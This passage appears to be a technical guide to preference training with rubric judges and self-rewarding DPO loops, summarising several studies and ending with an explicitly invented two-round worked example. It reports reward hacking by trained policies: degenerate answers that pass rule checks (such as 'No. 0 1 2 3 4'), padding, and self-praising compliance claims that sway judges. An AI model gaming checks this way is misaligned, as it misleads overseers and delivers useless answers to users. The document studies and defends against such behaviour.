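Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length was mostly an effect of the problem, not its cause. A single score for the whole rubric worked as well as ProRubric here and is simpler, but it recovered little in science and doesn't show which criterion failed.

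Every version scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still sums scores across groups, so extra material still raises the reward, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues blame may explain part of the remaining gap. Across seven benchmarks in four domains, ProRubric averaged 46.9, compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum and 39.2 without training. A developer can use the same grouping to score candidates for DPO pairs, though the study tested it only with GRPO.

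#### Two judges that disagree

In the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model's answers, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Trained policy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Weighted sum, science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
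| ProRubric, medicine | 33.1 | 80.2 |
| ProRubric, science | 1.6 | 59.7 |

Both judges preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy in medicine, which makes the decline there fairly convincing. They gave almost opposite verdicts in science and disagreed on whether ProRubric improved medical answers, so a developer who consulted only one judge could reach either conclusion in these cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's group descriptions and scored the results, although using another model's descriptions changed appropriateness by less than two points.

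### When answers pass the check and get worse

A program that counts correctly can still reward a useless answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for an explanation with the added rule that the answer contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the program's check. Judges gave this reply 2.0 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer without the rule.

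Yoon and colleagues then used such checks as the only reward in GRPO for five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The average share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. They also compared three published Olmo 3 models before and after the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. All three passed more checks and gave worse answers afterward. That stage also trained on other tasks, so the checks may not be the only cause.

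Their correction, CALIF, adds a measure of whether the answer still fits the request. It uses $\ell(y)$, the average log probability per token that the frozen starting model gives an answer when it sees the request without the added rules. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would be a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation. Before training, the starting model writes one answer with the rules and one without, and their values of $\ell$ become the limits $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of rules that an answer passes, its reward is normally

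$$r=\begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell(y)<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le \ell(y)\le \ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell(y)>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

The upper limit matters because a policy can exploit likelihood too. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded answers simply for being more likely, Qwen3-1.7B began to repeat predictable phrases. Its answers more than tripled in length, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

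With CALIF, the five set-ups passed 34.6% of prompts on average and kept their quality, at 4.59. Their gain in passed checks was less than half the gain from the plain reward, but much of the plain reward's gain came from answers that hardly addressed the request. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model could also preserve Qwen3-1.7B's quality, but the share of prompts passed then rose by less than one point.

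Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood measure with a judge. An answer that passed at least one check earned the same 0.1 bonus if the judge rated its quality above a threshold. The judge was either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Added to the program checks | Tülu 3 8B, passed (%) | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3-4B, passed (%) | Qwen3-4B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
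| CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Starting model as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 41.0 | 5.32 |

The larger judge led to higher quality scores in both cases, partly because the final evaluation used the same judging prompt. CALIF passed more checks and did better on most measures from three other instruction-following benchmarks, without running a judge. However, it relies on the starting model already answering the plain request well, and adding a judge is better when the model doesn't.

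### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have a cause other than judge error. For example, Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy wrote longer answers even when it trained on the answer key. The test beside each sign should therefore be run before anything is changed.

| Sign | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers keep getting longer | The rubric pays for added content and has no penalty for padding, or the judge favours length | Compare scores of long and short answers with the same trusted label | Group criteria that must hold together, penalise unrequested material, and balance length across pairs |
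| The score rises while outside accuracy stays flat or falls | The judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet | Score saved versions of the policy with a stronger judge and on tasks with known answers | Go back to the version with the best outside results, then split compound criteria, add programs or use a stronger judge |
| Answers praise themselves or claim compliance | The judge treats the claim as evidence | Count such claims before and after training, then delete them and score the answers again | Check rules with programs and add a criterion against self-evaluation |
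| Strong judges disagree about the trained policy | They weigh breadth, brevity or accuracy differently, or one shares the training judge's bias | Have people compare a sample of the disputed answers without seeing the verdicts | Decide which qualities the task needs, write them into the rubric and audit the judge again |
| Gains vanish once style is controlled | Headings, bold text or length sway the judge | Compare results with and without style correction, and check whether removing the formatting changes the verdict | Remove decorative formatting before judging, and drop pairs that differ mainly in style |

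## Repeating the loop with a changing model

After a round of DPO, the training pairs include answers that the policy now gives less often. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer can keep using the old pairs. The researchers took two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and trained each for two more rounds, either on the old pairs or on pairs made from the model's latest answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

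| Training pairs | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 | Llama-3-8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| New answers, judged by the prompted model | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| New answers, scored by DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Zephyr started at 12.7 and Llama at 18.2. Zephyr fell far below its starting score after a second round on old pairs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stale data and overfitting. New answers prevented that drop, but the size of the gain depended on how the model scored them. DICE, the method in the last row, is described below. All the figures are somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on the same benchmark.

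The prompts should change between rounds too. As the policy improves, more prompts get only right answers and yield no useful pair, so harder prompts have to replace them. The rubric needs new criteria when the policy develops a fault that no existing criterion covers.

### A fixed judge or the policy itself

A fixed external judge applies the same standard in every round, which makes the rounds comparable. Its errors also stay the same, and each round of training can further favour answers that trigger them. The judge can also become less reliable as the policy improves, because more of the pairs then consist of two strong answers. In the health experiment described earlier, rubrics written from the prompt alone were much less reliable on pairs of strong answers than on pairs of weak ones.

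A policy that judges its own answers needs no second model, and its judging may improve along with its writing. But it has the same gaps in knowledge when judging as when writing. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Seven of its eight answers repeat this, and one correctly adds that sulphur dioxide does it too. When the model judges the answers, it marks the correct one as mistaken. That answer becomes the rejected one, and DPO makes the true statement rarer in the next round.

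Scores are also harder to interpret when the policy judges its own answers. If the average score rises from one round to the next, the answers may have improved, or the judge may have started giving higher scores to answers of the same quality.

### The first self-rewarding loops

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could supply its own labels for several rounds. Earlier versions of repeated DPO used a separate, fixed reward model. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had ranked, and kept the scores that agreed with the human order. The rubric gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

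In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each, scored every answer three times and averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair unless they tied. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Judge's agreement with human rankings (%) | Average answer length (characters) |
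|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The AlpacaEval 2 win rate doubled, but answer length more than doubled, and the win rate is not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and likewise found that each round improved on the last. Accuracy on benchmarks with known answers fell slightly over the two rounds, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions.

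The judge improved by three points even though neither round contained any judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improved because it is a form of instruction following. The gain is small enough to be partly chance, and it was less steady for the answers that matter most, those the judge gave a perfect score. The share of these that human annotators had ranked above all the alternatives was 41.5% before DPO, 44.3% after one round and 43.2% after two. The test also used answers from an older public collection, so it couldn't show whether the judge stayed accurate on the policy's new answers. Yuan and colleagues did not measure calibration.

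### Training the model to judge

If a policy's answers improve faster than its judging, its labels eventually stop helping. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore builds preference pairs for judgments as well as for answers. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times, for a total of about 385,000 judgments. The answer pairs were based on average scores, with a correction for length. The chosen answer was the shortest of those that scored close to the best, and the rejected answer was the longest of those that scored close to the worst.

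To train the model's judging, the method chose, for each prompt, the answer whose eleven scores varied most. The same model then compared the judgments behind those scores in pairs and decided which had applied the rubric more accurately. It compared each pair in both orders, and the method gave less weight to wins in the favoured position. If judgments shown first won 60% of the time, a win for the judgment shown first counted 0.4 and a win for the one shown second counted 0.6. A Bradley–Terry fit turned the wins into a score for each judgment, and the highest- and lowest-scoring judgments became a DPO pair.

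The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding, which had the same length correction but no training on judgments. In the test of judging, each model picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama, and GPT-4 labelled the same pair. Ties count as half.

| Measure | Judging trained? | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | No | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
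| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | Yes | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4 (%) | No | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Yes | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

Training on judgments improved the judge in early rounds, but by the fourth round it agreed with GPT-4 only as often as the judge without that training. The policy's four-point lead may come from better labels in earlier rounds, though the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Agreement with human rankings rose at first and then fell, perhaps because the policy's answers had become less like the ones people had ranked.

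Training on judgments also damaged the judge's scale. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were the same, it went from no clear preference for either position to picking the first judgment 88% of the time. Training on those preferences inflated the judge's scores, raising its average for answers from the original Llama from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The same model wrote those answers each time, so the rise came entirely from the judge.

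The method in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trained on judgments in the first two rounds but used only answer pairs in the last two. The paper names the remaining position bias and the crowding of scores near the top as its main limitations. A judge whose scores average 4.7 has little room to separate good answers from excellent ones.

### Scoring with DPO's own reward

DICE, from Chen and colleagues, avoids a written judgment altogether. After DPO, the policy's implicit reward already gives a number for every answer, so two copies of the model are enough to score new candidates. In round $t$ the score is

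$$r_t(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha\,|y|$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the reference model from the previous round, $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for length. Chen and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest.

Leave out the penalty and suppose the next round reaches the exact optimum for this reward. The known form of that optimum gives

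$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t/\beta}=\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}$$

An answer that the previous round made three times as likely would therefore become three times as likely again, before rescaling. In practice, best-and-worst pairs don't bring the model to this optimum, but the formula shows that training with this reward tends to repeat the last change, including its mistakes.

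Length is the clearest case. Without a length penalty, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the penalty weight $\alpha$ that made the average lengths nearly equal. With that weight, the first round raised Zephyr's length-corrected win rate to 19.0. The win rate was 15.9 with no penalty and 14.9 with twice the penalty, which made the answers too short.

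They also drew half of each round's training data from old UltraFeedback pairs, to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned in the first DPO stage. This even mix gave the best result over two rounds. But after the first round, Zephyr scored 18.9 with only new pairs and 19.0 with the mix, so the old pairs had made no visible difference yet.

On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A conventional reward model trained on the same preferences agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 preferences agreed 65.6% of the time. The implicit reward is therefore competitive with conventional reward models at ranking a model's own answers. These figures do not measure calibration. Chen and colleagues also found no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

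#### When a model's two rewards disagree

A self-rewarding model can score an answer by writing a judgment or through its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in a self-rewarding Mistral-7B. The model's written judgments were right only about half the time on RewardBench, and a judge that guesses at random would disagree with any other judge on about half of all pairs. The disagreement may therefore mostly reflect poor written judgments.

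The result was more worrying with a stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its length-corrected rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after the first round and then fell to 24.0%. Its answers nearly doubled in length over the three rounds. A developer who looked only at the raw rate would have run two more rounds after the length-corrected rate peaked.

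Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to train the two rewards to agree and to use a pair for DPO only when they agree on it. This raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected rate from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds. The version for the weaker Mistral-7B reached 24.9%, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained with a strong external reward model. Pairs on which the rewards agreed were also more often ranked correctly on RewardBench.

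Agreement between the two rewards is useful for filtering, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both come from the same weights and the same factual error can make both wrong. The remedy also trains the judgments to be confident, which pushes their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues report the accuracy of these judgments but not their calibration, so a developer should check the probabilities before using them as soft labels.

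### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (January 2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can stabilise a model that starts out unsure of its answers. Their self-reward is simpler than any described so far. It is the log probability the model gives an answer, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, with no rubric and no verdict. With $\beta$ as the weight of the drift penalty, the ideal update is then

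$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares every probability and then rescales. If three possible answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, they move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round and to 87%, 11% and 2% after two. The most likely answer gains whether it is right or wrong, so if the second answer is correct, its probability falls from 30% to 11% over the two rounds.

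The main theorem accordingly bounds how often the model remains unsure of its own favourite answer $y^*$:

$$\Pr\big[\pi_T(y^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(cn)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $S$ stays the same however many rounds there are, while $I_T$ depends on the starting model. $T$ is the number of rounds, $n$ is the number of samples per round, and $\delta$ sets how sure the model must be. $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y^*\mid x)$ over prompts, which is large when the starting model is unsure. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Fu and colleagues make three assumptions:

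- The class of models under consideration contains the ideal updated model.
- The model gives its favourite answer a probability of at least $c>0$ on every prompt and in every round.
- The favourite answer always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least $\gamma>0$ in log probability.

The term $I_T$ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and Fu and colleagues present this as the reason iteration works. But the minimum $c$ covers the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. $I_T$ is therefore never larger than $S$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

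The bound is also uninformative for long answers. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and the bound falls below 1 only with more than $10^{22}$ samples. The theory reasonably explains how a model becomes consistent on short answers, but it does not provide guarantees for a loop in which a judge applies a rubric, or guarantee that the favoured answers are true.

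### Anchoring the judge to outside evidence

A model's scores for its own answers stay useful longer if an outside source keeps correcting them. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.4 to do this. Their method, SEE, trains a model to answer a prompt and then predict the scores GPT-5.4 will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each short stretch of reinforcement learning changes the model's answers, so its predictions no longer match GPT-5.4's scores. SEE then takes recent answers, replaces the predicted scores with GPT-5.4's actual ones, and trains only on the score tokens. It samples across the whole scale because middling scores would otherwise dominate, and the model would predict high and low scores poorly.

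Fifteen such cycles needed only 160 different examples. The average error in Qwen3-4B-Base's predictions fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 9, depending on the benchmark, and the quality of its answers held steady or improved slightly. Zhang and colleagues call this better calibration, but they measure it against GPT-5.4's scores. If GPT-5.4 scores long answers too highly, a model that predicts those scores accurately will too.

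Tasks with checkable answers provide a more reliable reference point. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity, some are written by people, and others target known tricks for getting a higher ranking. One of these forbids opening with praise for the user. Another forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good, which would catch the compliance claims in Liu and Wang's experiment.

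The developers first used preference data to train the model as a judge. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating this judge, or critic, on the policy's latest answers to tasks that a program can check. If the critic favors a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, the program's result reveals the mistake and can correct the critic. The developers expect this to improve the critic's verdicts on tasks without such a check, such as creative writing.

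That transfer is plausible but unproven. The account of the critic includes no accuracy or calibration figures and no comparison with a fixed critic. Kimi K2's strong results on open-ended benchmarks reflect its whole training, so they can't show whether the transfer occurred. Afrin and Shihab found that corrections fitted on one kind of task often made calibration worse on another, which is a reason for caution. Kimi K2's developers also acknowledge that their rubrics may favour confident answers, because the rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedging even when the question is uncertain.

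*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's family of open models, describes using one model both to write answers and to score them with the help of rubrics when tasks are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning trains both skills together, and the developers no longer use a conventional reward model. They say that a small, varied set of human labels was enough and that the scoring is highly robust, but the passage gives no figures to support either claim. It doesn't report the number of labels, the model's agreement with people or any measure of calibration, and it doesn't explain how the model is rewarded for judging.

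Ordinary text can supply a weaker anchor when there are no labels. In rubric-based self-play on pre-training text, a model uses a passage to write a task and a rubric, then trains on its own answers as scored by that rubric. If the model doesn't see the passage when it answers, the rubric can contain facts that the answers get wrong, so the judge has an advantage even though both roles use the same model. However, an error in the passage or in the model's reading of it becomes a criterion, and a good answer that takes a different approach from the passage can lose points.

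### Steps for one round

The following protocol works with either kind of judge. It assumes that the developer chose an outside test and wrote down the stopping rules before the first round.

1. **Sample fresh answers.** Draw several candidates per prompt from the current policy. Replace prompts that gave no usable pair last time with harder or different ones.
2. **Label a new audit sample.** Use single answers to check the scores and pairs picked by the selection rule to check the labels. Add some deliberately bad answers, and report the results on them separately.
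3. **Recalibrate.** Test the old correction on the new labels first, because the size of its error shows how far the judge has slipped, as it can when problems get harder. Then refit the correction as described earlier. If the judge itself has changed, have it rescore a fixed set of old answers, as any shift on those comes from the judge.
4. **Build the pairs and mix in old data.** A quarter to a half is a reasonable starting share. Use old pairs with labels from people or verifiers where possible, since replaying a judge's old mistakes reinforces them.
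5. **Train from the current policy.** The current policy normally becomes the new reference model as well. The penalty for drift then starts again from zero, so several small rounds can add up to a large change. Keep the original model for comparison.
6. **Run the outside test.** It should contain tasks with known answers and blind comparisons by people, and nothing from it should enter training. Compare the new policy with the last accepted one, and look for the warning signs from the previous section.
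7. **Apply the rules.** Keep the last accepted policy if the new one doesn't clearly beat it. Repair the rubric or judge if too many selected labels are wrong. Replace the judge if it still can't separate the best candidates after a repair, or if its scores have crowded together at the top of the scale.

When the policy judges itself, the developer should also freeze one copy as the judge for the whole round. Otherwise two candidates for the same prompt might get scores from different judges. Two or three rounds is a sensible plan, because the gains soon faded for Chen and colleagues and for Zhou and colleagues' ordinary self-rewarding model.

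### Two rounds with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An external judge estimates the probability that an answer is good, and gives only the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The developer sets three rules:

- A chosen answer must have at least a 75% chance of being good.
- At least 90% of the labels on selected pairs must be right in the audit.
- A new policy must gain more than the margin of error on 1,000 tasks with known answers.

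In each round, people label 200 single answers from the current policy:

| Judge's score | Round 1, answers | Round 1, good | Round 2, answers | Round 2, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 64 (80%) | 140 | 98 (70%) |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 18 (45%) |
| 0.2 | 60 | 9 (15%) | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| All | 200 | 103 (52%) | 200 | 119 (60%) |

In round 1, the correction turns a score of 0.9 into 0.80, so answers with that score can be chosen. People label 200 of the selected pairs and agree with the judge on 184, or 92%. The developer trains on 6,000 new pairs and 2,000 old ones with human labels. On the outside test, the new policy solves 110 tasks that the starting model failed and fails 70 that the starting model solved. Accuracy rises 4.0 points, from 62.0% to 66.0%, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the developer accepts the new policy.

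In round 2, the accepted policy writes the candidates. The judge's average score has risen from 0.60 to 0.77, but the share of good answers has risen only from 52% to 60%. The old correction would have put that share at 68%. After the correction is refitted, an answer with a score of 0.9 has a 70% chance of being good, so no answer meets the 75% minimum.

The labels have become worse too. Of 200 pairs picked with the old correction, only 166 (83%) are labeled correctly. The label is right in 108 of the 140 pairs where the chosen answer is longer (77%), and in 58 of the other 60 (97%). The developer reads the mislabeled pairs and finds that the judge has been rewarding sections that nobody asked for.

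The developer adds a criterion against unrequested material, has a stronger model judge the top two candidates for each prompt, and audits the new set-up on fresh samples. Lowering the 75% minimum instead would admit more pairs without correcting their labels. With the new set-up, a score of 0.9 means an 81% chance of being good, and 182 of 200 selected pairs (91%) have the right label.

Training uses 5,000 new pairs and 2,500 old ones. On the outside test, the resulting policy solves 60 tasks that the accepted policy failed, but fails 55 that the accepted policy solved. Accuracy rises from 66.0% to 66.5%, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The developer keeps the policy from round 1 and stops.
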